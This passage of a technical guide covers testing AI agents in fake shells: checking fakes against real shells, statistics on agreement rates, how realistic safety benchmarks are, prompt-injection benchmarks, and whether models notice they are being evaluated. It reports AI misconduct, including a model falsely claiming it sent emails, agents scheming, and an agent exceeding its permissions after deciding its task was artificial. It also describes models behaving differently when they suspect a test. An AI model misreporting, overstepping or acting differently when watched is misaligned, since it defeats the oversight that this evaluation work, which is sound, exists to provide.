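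A simulated shell that computes its answers costs almost nothing beyond the time to set it up. A model-simulated shell must reread the whole session for every command. If each command and its output add 500 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), the fiftieth call reads 25,000 tokens and the whole session about 640,000, although many providers charge less for text they have just processed. Testing adds to the cost. Castellani and colleagues used about 940,000 tokens to test one group of 10 to 14 tools with 8 to 10 calls each, or roughly 7,000 to 12,000 tokens per call. The Qwen team values simulated environments because it can create many different ones and control what happens in them, and says that saving money is not the reason to use them.

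A model-simulated shell has a wider range, so it suits rare situations that are hard to set up, such as a failing disk or a proprietary system the tester cannot install, as long as the output does not need to be exact.

When a simulated shell goes wrong, it usually prints "command not found" or reports a limit, and the tester can search the log for those messages. Subtler faults, such as a different column width in `ls -l`, are the same on every run, so one correction removes them. A model-simulated shell's typical errors are reporting success when a command should fail, losing an earlier change, miscounting, and rejecting a valid command. These errors look like normal terminal output, so searching the log won't find them. The tester has to work out what a real shell would have printed, or run the command in one.

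## Checking a fake against a real shell

To find a fake's less obvious faults, the builder can run the same commands in both the fake and a real shell and compare the results. Developers of simulated shells do this routinely, and the method also works for tables of fixtures and stateful fakes.

### Choosing the commands

The best sample of test commands comes from the logs of agents doing the kind of work the fake is for. Builders who list commands from memory will mostly test the ones they remembered when they wrote the fake.

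The compatibility page of gbash (2026), another simulated shell, lists a pass rate of 93.23%, or 179 of the 192 shell features in its scope. This rate doesn't measure how often an agent's commands would work, because an obscure feature counts as much as the pipe, which agents use constantly.

Random scripts can uncover faults that no log would show. Bashkit's tests assemble them from templates, 50 per test by default, and compare the results with those from real bash. In version 0.4.0, the generated values contain only letters, digits and underscores, and no template writes to a file, so passing every test would not show whether Bashkit handles `rm` or file names with spaces correctly. A later version also runs scripts that are closer to real use, taken from popular agent skills (shared packages of instructions for agents), with stubs for outside programs such as `npm` and `curl`.

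The sample should include failed commands, even when the agent's mistakes caused the failures. Suppose 75 of 500 logged commands failed in the real shell. A fake that always reports success is wrong about all 75, so it can agree with the real shell on at most 85% of the commands. Without those 75 commands, the same fake could score 100%.

### Running both shells

1. Choose one real shell as the reference and write down its version and those of its tools. Real shells disagree with each other. In Oil Shell's *spec test index*, which lists 46 cases for the test command `[ ]`, bash passes 44 and dash, a smaller shell, passes 38. On Debian and Ubuntu, Python's `subprocess.run` uses dash when a harness passes it a command line with `shell=True`, so bash would be the wrong reference for such a harness.
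2. Put the same starting files at the same paths in both shells. The recorder of rust-bash, a simulated shell written in Rust, copies its virtual files into a temporary directory for real bash. A script that reads `/data/names.txt` by its full path would therefore find the file in the fake but not in the real shell.
3. Give both shells the same working directory, environment and input. The recorder empties the real environment before it adds the variables for the test. In just-bash, the `replaceEnv` option does the same for the fake.
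4. Run the command in both with a time limit. The recorder allows 10 seconds.
5. Compare the exit code, the output, the error text and the files that remain.

The real shell needs to run in a disposable container or virtual machine without network access or real credentials. rust-bash's recorder starts `/bin/bash` directly on the developer's machine, which is acceptable for test scripts the project's developers wrote. But if a model issued `rm -rf /home/dev`, running it this way would delete the developer's files.

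Some values, such as process numbers and commit identifiers, differ on every run, so a fake's output can differ from the real shell's even when the fake is correct. To find these values, the tester can run each command in the real shell in two fresh containers and compare the outputs, then replace each value that changed with a placeholder. Numbered placeholders such as `<ID1>` and `<ID2>` are better than a single `<ID>` because they still show whether a later line refers to the same commit. `find` does not sort its results, so the tester should sort both lists before comparing them, but should not reorder the output of `sort`, where the order matters.

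Whether a difference in white space counts as a mismatch is a matter of judgement. One of bash's own test scripts, in a copy kept by CentOS, prints a warning that output differing only in the amount of white space is not an error. But an agent may cut a column out of a listing by character position, and then one extra space changes the result. Agreement between the fake and the real shell is therefore worth calculating both with and without white-space differences.

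### Faults that output does not show

Suppose a fake returns empty output and exit code 0 for `mv draft.txt final.txt`, which renames a file, but doesn't update its virtual files.

| | Output | Exit code | Files afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shell | None | 0 | `final.txt` |
| Fake | None | 0 | `draft.txt` |

The fake and the real shell return the same output and exit code here, so comparing only those misses the fault unless a later command reads `final.txt`. The same problem occurs with other commands that print nothing on success, such as `rm` and `sed -i`, which edits a file in place.

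The simulated shells' own tests are weak at checking the files a script leaves behind. Bashkit's result records hold output and an exit code for each shell. rust-bash and *oracle.rs* in wasmsh, another simulated shell, also capture the real shell's error text, but neither saves the resulting files. A test author can add `; ls` to a script to include a file listing in the output, but must remember to do so. Stack Overflow's *Rewriting Bash scripts in Go using black box testing* (2022) describes a more thorough approach using Bats, a bash test framework that can check file contents and environment variables as well as output and exit codes.

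The tester should compare the names, contents and permissions of all files, along with empty directories and the targets of symbolic links. The tester should read the fake's virtual files through the library's own functions, because if they ran `find` inside the fake instead, a fault in its `find` would look like a fault in every other command. If the shell stays open between commands, the tester should also compare its working directory and variables.

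To measure an agreement rate, the tester should run each command in the fake from the state the real session had at that point. If the tester instead replays a whole session in the fake, one failed `mkdir` can cause a dozen later disagreements. Replaying whole sessions is still useful as a separate test, because it shows whether the fake's small errors add up.

### What 470 agreements out of 500 mean

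Suppose the two shells agree on 470 of 500 commands, or 94%. Another sample of 500 would give a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval shows by how much the result might be off. The Wilson interval suits proportions near 100%. With *p* as the observed proportion, *n* as the number of commands and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

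For *p* = 0.94 and *n* = 500, this gives about 91.6% to 95.8%.

The formula assumes the commands are independent, but disagreements cluster within sessions, just as missing fixtures do. To account for this, the tester can take only one command from each session. Alternatively, the tester can draw whole sessions at random with replacement thousands of times, recalculate the rate each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

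A high average can also hide poor agreement on the commands that matter most. Suppose 10 of the 500 commands delete or overwrite files, and the fake matches the real shell on only 3 of them. If it matches on 467 of the other 490, overall agreement is still 94%, but agreement on the destructive commands is 30%, with an interval from about 11% to 60%. If the fake reports a successful deletion where a real shell would have refused, a tester will record damage that could not have happened.

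Destructive commands therefore need a separate sample. It should include `rm`, `mv`, `git reset --hard`, redirections that overwrite a file, and any other command whose effect the tester plans to count. Ten correct answers out of ten are weak evidence, because the lower confidence limit is only 72%, compared with about 96% for 100 out of 100. The tester should report this rate separately, since adding 100 destructive commands to the main sample would make them far more common there than in real sessions.

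Model-simulated shells need several runs per command because their replies vary. The judge's terminal scores for Qwen's simulators can't replace comparing their output with a real shell's, because the judge accepted made-up output that was plausible.

### Two checks of simulated services

Two research teams have compared fake interfaces for applications such as Gmail with recordings of the real ones. Neither study covers shells, so they are evidence about the method but don't show how accurate a fake shell will be.

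Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built mock versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack for *CLAWSBENCH*, a test of office agents. They captured 169 pairs of requests and responses from real accounts and checked whether the mocks returned the same fields and types of value, and whether a request changed the same things. They fixed 11 recurring classes of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real services.

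The most common bug was a mock returning a complete record after a change, when the real service returned only a few fields. A fake shell makes a similar mistake if its `cp` prints "1 file copied". Another bug was returning a fixed value where the real service calculates one, like a fake `ls -l` that shows the same file size after every edit. Captured responses can't expose faults in functions for which none were captured. For Gmail, the team had 33 pairs for 62 implemented functions, so at least 29 functions had none.

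*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the team's simulated tools agreed with real ones. A language model read real calls and responses, then wrote Python versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app with chat and calendars. The team tested these on 50 real interactions, 25 of which had failed. For each interaction, they worked out what the account must have contained beforehand and loaded it into the simulation, so that a call wouldn't fail just because a user was missing. As a baseline, they used tools based on the documentation alone.

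| | Based on real calls | Based on documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that also succeeded | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Real failures that also failed | 24 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 58.0% |
| F1 score | 93.8% | 53.3% |
| Similarity of the text (TF-IDF, from 0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.21 |

The F1 score combines the proportion of simulated successes that were right with the proportion of real successes that the simulation reproduced. The baseline rejected more than half of the valid calls, so a fake written from manual pages may also reject valid commands. The accuracy happens to match the 94% in the shell example, but with only 50 cases the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 98%. Accuracy also covers only whether a call succeeded. The similarity of 0.74 indicates that the wording still differed, which matters because an agent reads the wording.

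The team's method of collecting failures would work for shells. They changed valid calls by giving a value of the wrong type, leaving out a required field, exceeding a limit or combining contradictory settings. A shell tester could write `head -n three names.txt`, or `tar -c -x`, which combines the options for creating and unpacking an archive.

### How agreement declines

A fake can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the real tools change. Ubuntu 25.10, a version of Linux from October 2025, replaced many of its basic commands with new ones written in Rust. OMG! Ubuntu (2025) reported that the new `date` had a bug: it always returned the current time when a script requested a file's timestamp. Rainer-Harbach (2025), in *Unattended upgrades broken in 25.10 due to Rust coreutils date bug*, explained that the script that installs updates therefore always calculated a file's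 age as zero, so it never ran the updates. Ubuntu listed container images among the affected systems.

A fixture for `date -r notes.txt`, which prints when the file last changed, would have been wrong for the faulty version and right again after the repair. A comparison that replaced every timestamp with a placeholder would have missed the bug, since both shells print a valid date. So the tester should give the starting files fixed modification times and compare those times exactly.

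Program locations also vary between systems. According to rfxn, a script that calls `/usr/bin/cp` works on Debian 12 and Ubuntu 22.04 but fails on CentOS 6, where `cp` exists only in `/bin`.

Recordings from a Mac can also be wrong for a fake Linux shell. Most Linux systems use GNU versions of the basic commands, while those on macOS descend from BSD, a branch of Unix. GNU `sed -i 's/old/new/' notes.txt` replaces text in the file. The BSD version treats `s/old/new/` as the suffix for a backup file, tries to read `notes.txt` as an editing instruction, and fails. If a fake Linux container returns this error, the agent may try to fix a command that was correct.

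just-bash's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide for people and agents who work on its code, describes a safeguard. Its tests compare the simulated shell with stored results from real bash, and a developer who corrects a result to match Linux can mark it as locked. An ordinary re-recording then leaves it alone, but a forced one on a Mac would overwrite it. Locked results also stay the same when Linux changes, so somebody has to check them by hand.

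### Keeping the fake up to date

The fake's maintainers should repeat the comparison:

- after any change to the reference image, including security updates;
- after an update to the fake, since go-bash and similar libraries still change their output;
- when a new model or a new kind of task starts using the fake, because the commands will be different;
- shortly before a run whose results people will rely on. Li and colleagues captured or refreshed their recordings within two weeks of their tests.

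The comparison involves no model, so it is practical to run every night. At the speed quoted earlier for Firecracker, starting a virtual machine for each of 500 commands would take about a minute.

Whoever changes the reference image should start the comparison, and one named person should be responsible for the fixtures. A script can record new results and propose them as a change, but that person should read them before accepting them. If the test machine's disk is full, an automatic update would save "No space left on device" as the correct output of a dozen commands.

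When the two shells give different results, the tester should first repeat the command from fresh copies and check that the files and settings were the same. If the difference remains, the real shell's result is correct by definition, even if a bug caused it, because the fake is supposed to reproduce what the agent would see there. The maintainer then corrects the fake. If that would take too much work, removing the command from the fake is safer than leaving a wrong answer, because the fake will then fail closed. The tester should also find earlier sessions that used the command and repeat those whose results depended on it.

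Some differences are harmless enough to keep. Li and colleagues left two in place. In one, their Calendar mock always included certain details that the real service sometimes omits, but none of their scoring programs used those details. In Bashkit's tests, the label `bash_diff` marks a known difference and includes the reason for it.

Bashkit leaves tests with that label out of its comparison with real bash. This is convenient for developers, but an agreement rate should include known differences, because leaving them out inflates it. If a tester labelled 20 of the 30 disagreements in the example as known and excluded them, the rate would rise from 94% (470 out of 500) to 98% (470 out of 480) without any improvement in the fake.

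## What behaviour in a fake shell shows about behaviour in a real one

An agreement rate describes the fake shell's output, but testers usually want to learn about the model. What a test in a fake shell can show about the model depends on the claim the tester wants to make.

### Three claims about one command

Suppose a user asks a model to free some disk space, and the model writes `rm -rf "$CACHE_DIR"/*`, which deletes the contents of whatever directory the variable `CACHE_DIR` names. A spy logs the command and returns empty output with exit code 0. The tester might use this log to support any of three claims:

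- *The harness handled the command correctly.* The log shows whether the whole command reached the executor, and the next message to the model shows whether the result came back in the right format. The real executor's own code remains untested, because the fake replaced it.
- *The model attempted the command.* The log establishes this directly, since the model wrote the text before any executor received it. But the model may have been reacting to an earlier reply that the fake got wrong.
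- *The command would have caused harm.* The log can't establish this. If `CACHE_DIR` names a cache, the command deletes files that programs can rebuild. If nobody has set the variable, the shell reads the command as `rm -rf /*` and tries to delete everything on the disk.

To find out whether a logged command would do harm, the tester can run it in an isolated real shell with a copy of the user's files and settings. The log is enough to show what the model attempted in the fake shell, but predicting what it would attempt in a real one requires separate evidence.

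### A survey of 40 safety benchmarks

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, surveyed 40 benchmarks that test whether AI agents behave safely. They sorted them by how realistic the agent's environment is, which they call fidelity:

| Category | What the agent works with | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Recorded logs, with no live agent | 0 |
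| LLM-emulated | Replies written by a language model | 1 |
| Sandboxed | Real or structured tools in an isolated environment | 34 |
| Containerized | Real tools in containers or similar isolation | 4 |
| Live | Real websites and services | 1 |

The sandboxed category doesn't separate fake tools from real ones, because it includes both AgentHarm, whose tools are synthetic, and RAS-Eval, which can run real tools.

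Li and colleagues claim that unsafe rates are consistently higher in more realistic benchmarks than in less realistic ones that test similar risks. If so, results from fake shells would tend to make models look too safe. Their main example is the unsafe rate of 50–86% in OpenAgentSafety, where agents use a real shell, browser and other tools in containers, compared with 23.9% in ToolEmu, where GPT-4 writes the tools' replies.

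The two studies differ in too many ways for these figures to isolate the effect of realism. ToolEmu's 23.9% is the failure rate of the safest agent it tested, while OpenAgentSafety's 50–86% is a range that covers only tasks in which something unsafe could happen. ToolEmu dates from 2023 and OpenAgentSafety from 2025, so they tested different generations of models. They also used different tasks and scoring methods. A language model judged the results in ToolEmu, while OpenAgentSafety combines a model's judgement with fixed rules.

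Another comparison in the survey looks more convincing because the risk and the models stay the same. Li and colleagues ran the same twelve models on two benchmarks of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data the model reads. On InjecAgent, which they class as sandboxed, the attack never succeeded against ten of the models. On AgentDojo, which they class as containerized, it succeeded in 40% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The gap might seem to come from AgentDojo's more realistic environment.

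### AgentDojo is a fake too

AgentDojo is a stateful fake for office software, not a containerized environment. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its environment as a set of objects in a program's memory, such as an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, all filled with invented data. The tools are Python functions that read and change these objects. When an agent sends an email, a function adds an entry to a list, and no mail server is involved.

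Other researchers describe AgentDojo similarly. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) calls its environments simulated and stateful. Li and colleagues (a different group) mark it as lacking realistic tool execution in their benchmark comparison for AgentCanary. Even the survey calls it a simulation of tool use in another of its tables.

Moving AgentDojo to the sandboxed category changes the counts to 35 sandboxed and 3 containerized benchmarks. More importantly, it means the gap between InjecAgent and AgentDojo can't be evidence about containers, because neither result comes from a container. InjecAgent gives the model a single planted tool reply, whereas an agent in AgentDojo has to choose its own tools over several steps. The attacks are also worded differently, which can matter a great deal. When Debenedetti and colleagues addressed GPT-4o by another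 model's name in the planted text, the attack's success rate fell from 45.8% to 23.7%.

Three of the twelve models in the survey have an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues interpret this as real vulnerability, but in the original tests one of the attacker's goals was so difficult that GPT-4o never achieved it. Anyone relying on the 100% should first check the scoring code.

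More realistic tools may well lead to higher unsafe rates, but the survey doesn't show that they do. A proper test would change the tools and keep the tasks, models and scoring the same.

### What ToolEmu's 31.2% means

ToolEmu's main attraction is speed. Li and colleagues say an evaluation takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours with real sandboxes. They also give ToolEmu a "31.2% false positive rate", which is easy to misread. People reviewed the failures that ToolEmu flagged and confirmed 68.8% of them as real risks, so the 31.2% is the share they didn't confirm.

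A false positive rate is normally the share of safe cases that a test wrongly flags. Suppose ToolEmu flagged 250 of 1,000 runs, reviewers confirmed 172, and none of the other 750 runs contained a failure. The share of unconfirmed flags would be 78 out of 250, or 31.2%. But the 78 wrongly flagged runs and the 750 unflagged ones would make 828 safe runs, so the false positive rate would be 78 out of 828, or about 9%. Neither figure measures how many real failures ToolEmu missed.

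A tester who uses a model-simulated shell can do the same check by running the flagged commands in an isolated real shell, along with a random sample of unflagged commands to look for missed failures.

Prompt injection is another problem for simulators like ToolEmu. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the model that writes the tool replies, or the one that judges the result, might also follow planted instructions. For example, a planted instruction to report success might lead a model-simulated shell to show the agent a successful upload when a real shell would have rejected it. Fixtures and ordinary program code don't have this weakness.

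### Missing commands can make a model look safe

An agent may avoid causing harm only because it can't carry out the harmful task. The survey borrows the phrase "security by incompetence" for this. Debenedetti and colleagues observed it in weaker models, which often followed the planted instructions but then failed to complete the attacker's task. A fake shell that lacks a command the harmful task requires can have the same effect on a capable model.

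Suppose a planted message asks the model to pack a folder with `tar` and upload the archive with `curl`. If the fake shell has `tar` but not `curl`, the log will still contain the attempted upload. If `tar` is missing, the model may give up before it tries the upload, and then a tester who searches the log for `curl` will find nothing.

A single missing tool can greatly change how a model behaves. The survey describes a 2026 study in which Hopman and colleagues measured scheming, where a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. Removing one tool reduced the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. The models had not become more trustworthy, so a tester who left out that tool by accident would have badly underestimated the risk.

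For every attack, AgentDojo stores a sequence of tool calls that achieves the attacker's goal. A similar check would work for shells. Before involving any model, a tester can write down the commands that would complete the harmful act and run them through the fake. If the fake rejects one of them, a clean log from that test is weak evidence that the model wouldn't complete the act in a real shell. This check covers only the command sequences the tester thought of, so the tester should also read the commands from the actual runs that the fake didn't recognise.

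Testers also need to measure how much useful work a model does. Of the 40 benchmarks in the survey, 24 measure only safety, so a model that refused every task would get a perfect score on them. Testers can run the same tasks without the planted message and count how many the model completes. If it completes only a few, an absence of unsafe commands is poor evidence of good judgement.

### How implausible replies change behaviour

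A wrong reply from a fake shell can provoke misconduct. Suppose the fake shell reports success for `rm cache.db` but leaves the file in its virtual directory. The model lists the directory, sees the file is still there and tries `rm -f`. When that has no effect either, it tries `sudo rm -rf`, which runs the deletion with administrator rights. A tester who counts uses of `sudo` will record an escalation that a real shell would never have prompted.

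Missing tools can also lead a model to make false reports. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examines simulated audits, in which one model plays the user and writes all the tool replies for the model under test. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.8 had no email tool and had only written a file, but it told a director that it had sent a compliance notice to two people. The model was at fault for the false report, but the measured rate of such reports depends on how often the simulation leaves out a tool the task requires.

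Implausible replies can also suppress misconduct. If the fake's `git log` shows commits from next year, a model may stop to ask the user about them and never reach the step the tester wanted to observe. It may also conclude that it is in a test and behave more carefully. But suspicion doesn't always make a model careful. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), one agent decided after a broken tool reply that its task was artificial, then tried to do more than it was permitted to. The paper doesn't consider such suspicion the main explanation for its results.

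### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, and a 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues in which some models voiced suspicion in 17–21% of audits.

Most measurements of this kind come from the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Searching that text for the word "test" would be unreliable in a shell session, because programmers often run tests. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents in simulated workplaces, gives a judge model a list of remarks that don't count as awareness of being tested. The list includes "test" or "scenario" used as part of the story, moral reflection, and figures of speech such as "a test of my judgement". The judge has to quote the words that show awareness.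 It also distinguishes a model that calls its situation artificial from one that works out what the test measures. A judge for shell sessions would need further exceptions, such as `pytest`, directories named `tests` and the shell's own `test` command.

Voiced suspicion gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because the model can do so without mentioning it. Some providers also show only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also measure the realism win rate. They show the model a test session and a real one, ask which is more realistic, and count how often it picks the test session. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test session about half the time. They expect this measure to be closer to an upper bound, because a model may notice differences when asked that it would have ignored while working.

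How often models suspect they are being tested also varies with the setting. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots. In episodes with a hazardous task and visible reasoning, the models suspected an evaluation in 19% of those where they responded only once, but in 6% of those where they acted over several steps and saw the results. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and all involved robots, so the figures are not general rates for AI models and should not be applied to shells.

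### Does recognising a test change what the model does?

In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, but some tasks may both look more like tests and be easier to refuse. In one episode, however, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct response, then carried out the operator's order anyway.

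To show that awareness of being tested changes behaviour, an experiment has to vary how realistic the test appears and measure how behaviour changes. Ahlqvist and colleagues came close to this. In one version of their method, the auditing model revised each of its messages and tool replies eleven times, using criticism from a copy of the model under test. A single judge model, Claude Opus 5, then scored the sessions for voiced awareness and for concerning behaviour, which covers many kinds of misconduct. The table shows the judge's scores before and after the revisions, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

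| Model under test | Realism win rate | Voiced awareness | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% → 83% | 24 → 2 | 23 → 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 35% | 13 → 2 | 10 → 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% → 11% | 19 → under 1 | 14 → 16 |

Awareness fell sharply in all three models, and concerning behaviour rose clearly in two. Its change in the third, Claude Opus 4.7, was small enough to be due to chance. In a similar experiment with four models, the concerning score rose for three but fell for GPT-5.5, so greater realism does not always reveal more misconduct.

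The revisions also changed the scenarios, which makes these results hard to interpret. Sessions became longer, requests became less openly harmful, and the user put less pressure on the model. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station. In the original audit, a manager ordered it not to report a violation, and it later overrode that order. In the more realistic version, nobody gave such an order, and it stayed within its authority. It may have behaved better because it had no order to override, regardless of whether it believed it was being tested.

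A second technique from Ahlqvist and colleagues is closer to what a builder of a fake shell would do. They placed the model in a real harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, while the auditing model still wrote the tool replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6's realism win rate rose from 9% to 21%, but voiced awareness stayed about the same for all the models. Concerning behaviour rose slightly for most of them and fell slightly for two. Using the real harness is sensible, but a model can still notice that the replies are simulated.

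The fake shell's replies can reveal a test even if the task is harmless. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the opening requests from 50 real programming sessions and had the auditing model simulate the rest. With the best single technique, the realism win rate was below 20% for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Starting from a real session is more promising. The paper describes earlier work in which researchers replayed real conversations and let the model continue from there. In one such study, awareness of being tested was close to the level in ordinary use. A shell tester could similarly replay the first thirty commands of a recorded session and use the fake shell only for the commands that follow.

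A tester can also measure the effect of awareness directly by randomly assigning half of the runs to a machine called `eval-sandbox-01` and the other half to one with an ordinary name, keeping everything else identical. If the model mentions testing more often on the first machine but its unsafe rate is the same on both, the additional awareness made little difference. If the unsafe rate is lower on the first machine, this model behaves better when it suspects a test.

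### Running the same tasks in both shells

None of these studies gives a model the same tasks in a fake shell and in a real one. A tester can do this with a paired design, which runs every task once in each shell with the same model, instructions, harness and starting files. Before the runs begin, the tester should define an unsafe act by the commands the model writes, because the fake shell can't show their effects. The person or program that scores the logs shouldn't have information about which shell they came from.

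Suppose a tester runs 200 tasks this way and gets these results:

| | Unsafe in the real shell | Safe in the real shell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in the fake | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe in the fake | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

The unsafe rate is 10% in the fake and 17% in the isolated real shell. To judge whether the difference could be chance, the exact McNemar test uses only the 22 tasks with different results in the two shells. If the choice of shell made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 18, in either direction, is

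*p* = 2 × [C(22,0) + C(22,1) + C(22,2) + C(22,3) + C(22,4)] / 2²² ≈ 0.004

where C(22,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 22. Chance alone would rarely produce such a split, so the fake probably does give a lower unsafe rate. An approximate 95% confidence interval puts the difference between 2.5 and 11.5 percentage points. The pairing makes the test more sensitive: if the tester treated the two sets of runs as unrelated, an ordinary comparison of the rates would give a *p* of about 0.04.

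To find out why the results differ, the tester has to read the 18 sessions that were unsafe only in the real shell and look for missing commands, wrong replies or signs that the model realised the shell was fake. The fake may not have caused some of these 18 differences, because a model can behave differently when it repeats a task in the same shell. Repeating each task several times in both shells would show which differences persist. If the tester then adds a missing command to the fake, they need to compare the two shells again, preferably with new tasks.

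A high *p* wouldn't prove that the two shells are equivalent. If 3 tasks were unsafe only in the fake shell and 5 only in the real one, *p* would be about 0.73, but the real shell's unsafe rate could still plausibly be almost 4 percentage points higher. The tester should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and check whether the interval excludes it.

The isolated real shell is also a test environment, and a model may recognise it as one. Comparing the fake shell with the isolated real one shows how much the fake affects the result, but not how the model behaves when it works for a real user.

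### No unsafe act in 100 runs

Now suppose a model commits no unsafe act in 100 runs in a fake shell. The true rate may still be above zero. If the chance of an unsafe act is *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none in 100 runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.030

The result is therefore compatible with an unsafe rate of almost 3%, or nearly 300 unsafe acts in 10,000 sessions. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 runs without an unsafe act.

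The calculation also assumes that every run gave the model a chance to do something unsafe. If 40 of the 100 runs ended at a missing command before the model had that chance, only 60 count, and the bound rises to about 4.9%. If all 100 runs repeat one task, the bound applies only to that task.

The bound applies only to that model, those tasks and that fake shell, however high or low it is. In the paired example, the unsafe rate was 1.7 times as high in the real shell as in the fake one, and more runs in the fake shell would not have revealed the difference.

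## What a fake executor does and does not secure

A fake executor can protect the tester's machine very well even when it is a poor guide to how a model would behave in a real shell. The simplest fakes give the best protection, and each feature a builder adds makes that protection depend on more code.

### The guarantee

A command sent to a table of fixtures starts no program and changes none of the user's files. The executor matches the command against stored text and returns the stored output, and it contains no code for doing anything else. It handles `ls` and `rm -rf /` the same way, so unlike a filter, it doesn't need to recognise dangerous commands.

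The guarantee covers only commands that reach the table, so a second tool or a plugin server can still do damage. It also doesn't cover what the rest of the harness does with the command's text. Even a table of fixtures passes that text to the matcher and the log.

A matcher that uses regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) can stall the session on one long, unusual command, because with some patterns the time to check a line doubles with every extra character. Matching lists of arguments avoids this.

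The substitute `git` script shown earlier writes its arguments to a log file unchanged, so an argument that contains a line break can add a line that looks like a separate call. Bashkit escapes line breaks in its own logs to prevent this. A tester can get the same protection by saving each command as a JSON string. JSON also escapes terminal control codes, which can move the cursor or hide text and so conceal part of a command when someone prints the log. These faults can stall a test or falsify its record, but they don't start a program.

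### More abilities, more code to trust

A stateful fake is almost as safe as a table if its files exist only in memory. Some authors find it easier to use real files in a directory such as `/tmp/fake`. If the model then writes `rm ../../home/dev/notes.txt` and the fake simply appends that path to its own directory, the path resolves to `/home/dev/notes.txt`. The fake's own code then deletes a real file, even though no `rm` process starts.

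A simulated shell requires much more trust. Its parser, interpreter and several dozen commands all process text that the model wrote, and they usually run inside the harness's own process. That process often holds the key for the model provider's service, a network connection and the tester's permission to read and change files. A fault in the interpreter that let a script run code in the host language would give the script access to all of these. The only barrier between the script and the harness is the correctness of the interpreter, whereas the operating system's kernel separates them when a real shell runs in a container.

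Embedded programming languages, real directories and network access all add risk, and just-bash and Bashkit leave them off by default. Custom commands also add risk, but are easier to overlook. The developers of JustBash, a separate Elixir version of just-bash, say they treat custom commands as trusted code and don't sandbox them. A custom `pip` that returns a fixture is harmless, but a custom `git` that passed its arguments to the real `git` could let the model start a real program from inside the fake shell.

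In 2026, flaws came to light in SandboxJS and Terrarium, two sandboxes that confine code by controlling what a programming language can do. SandboxJS runs JavaScript, and Terrarium, from the AI company Cohere, runs Python. The flaws show that software of this general design can fail to confine code, but neither product is a simulated shell, so they don't show that just-bash or Bashkit has a similar flaw.

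Bashkit's own history is closer evidence. Its developers found and fixed two faults. The `jq` command, which processes data, could show a script the real machine's environment variables, and scripts could get forbidden database settings past the list that should have blocked them. The first fault is more worrying because harnesses often keep passwords and keys in environment variables.

### Three published threat models

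A threat model describes what an attacker might try, which defences exist and what remains exposed. The developers of just-bash, Bashkit and Strands Shell have all published their security assumptions:

| | just-bash 2.14.0 | Bashkit 0.8.0 | Strands Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | A script that tries to break out into the JavaScript engine or the real files | Any script, since all input may be malicious | An agent that might reach for things nobody allowed |
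| Main defences | Virtual files, no network by default, limits on loops and recursion | The same, plus storage limits, crash handling and redacted logs | One component that checks every file, network and credential operation |
| Admitted gaps | No virtual machine around the code | Incomplete time limits, faulty handling of some non-English characters | Deliberate overload, timing attacks, flaws in the engine itself |
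| When to add operating-system isolation | When the job needs arbitrary programs | No rule | When strangers may run hostile code |

just-bash's developers describe their code as designed to withstand break-outs, and they acknowledge that running it without a virtual machine adds risk. Their advice to use a virtual machine concerns what the shell can run and gives no rule for hostile scripts. An earlier description, which survives in a copy of just-bash kept by another developer, was more direct. It warned that scripts could overload the program and recommended operating-system isolation to anyone who needed protection from that. Version 2.14.0 has configurable limits, and the description no longer includes the recommendation. A later release, just-bash 3.0.2, still carries the beta label and the words "use at your own risk".

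Bashkit has by far the longest list of threats, with a status for each, but some of the labels don't match the text beside them. The developers label the threat of invisible characters in file names "mitigated", although the defence listed is path validation that they have only planned. They also label two related threats "mitigated", although the defence column reads "not detected". In other entries, they acknowledge that `sleep` can outlast the shell's time limit, and that the check on permitted web addresses can misjudge where a path ends if the permitted address contains non-English characters. They advise users to write those addresses in ASCII, the basic English character set, until the fault is fixed.

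The number of threats listed is a poor basis for ranking the three libraries, because a long list is a sign that the developers searched thoroughly. Bashkit's developers report 117 tests of their threat model and 53 of network security. These are good evidence that known faults will not return unnoticed, but the same people wrote the tests and the shell, so the tests may miss faults they did not think of.

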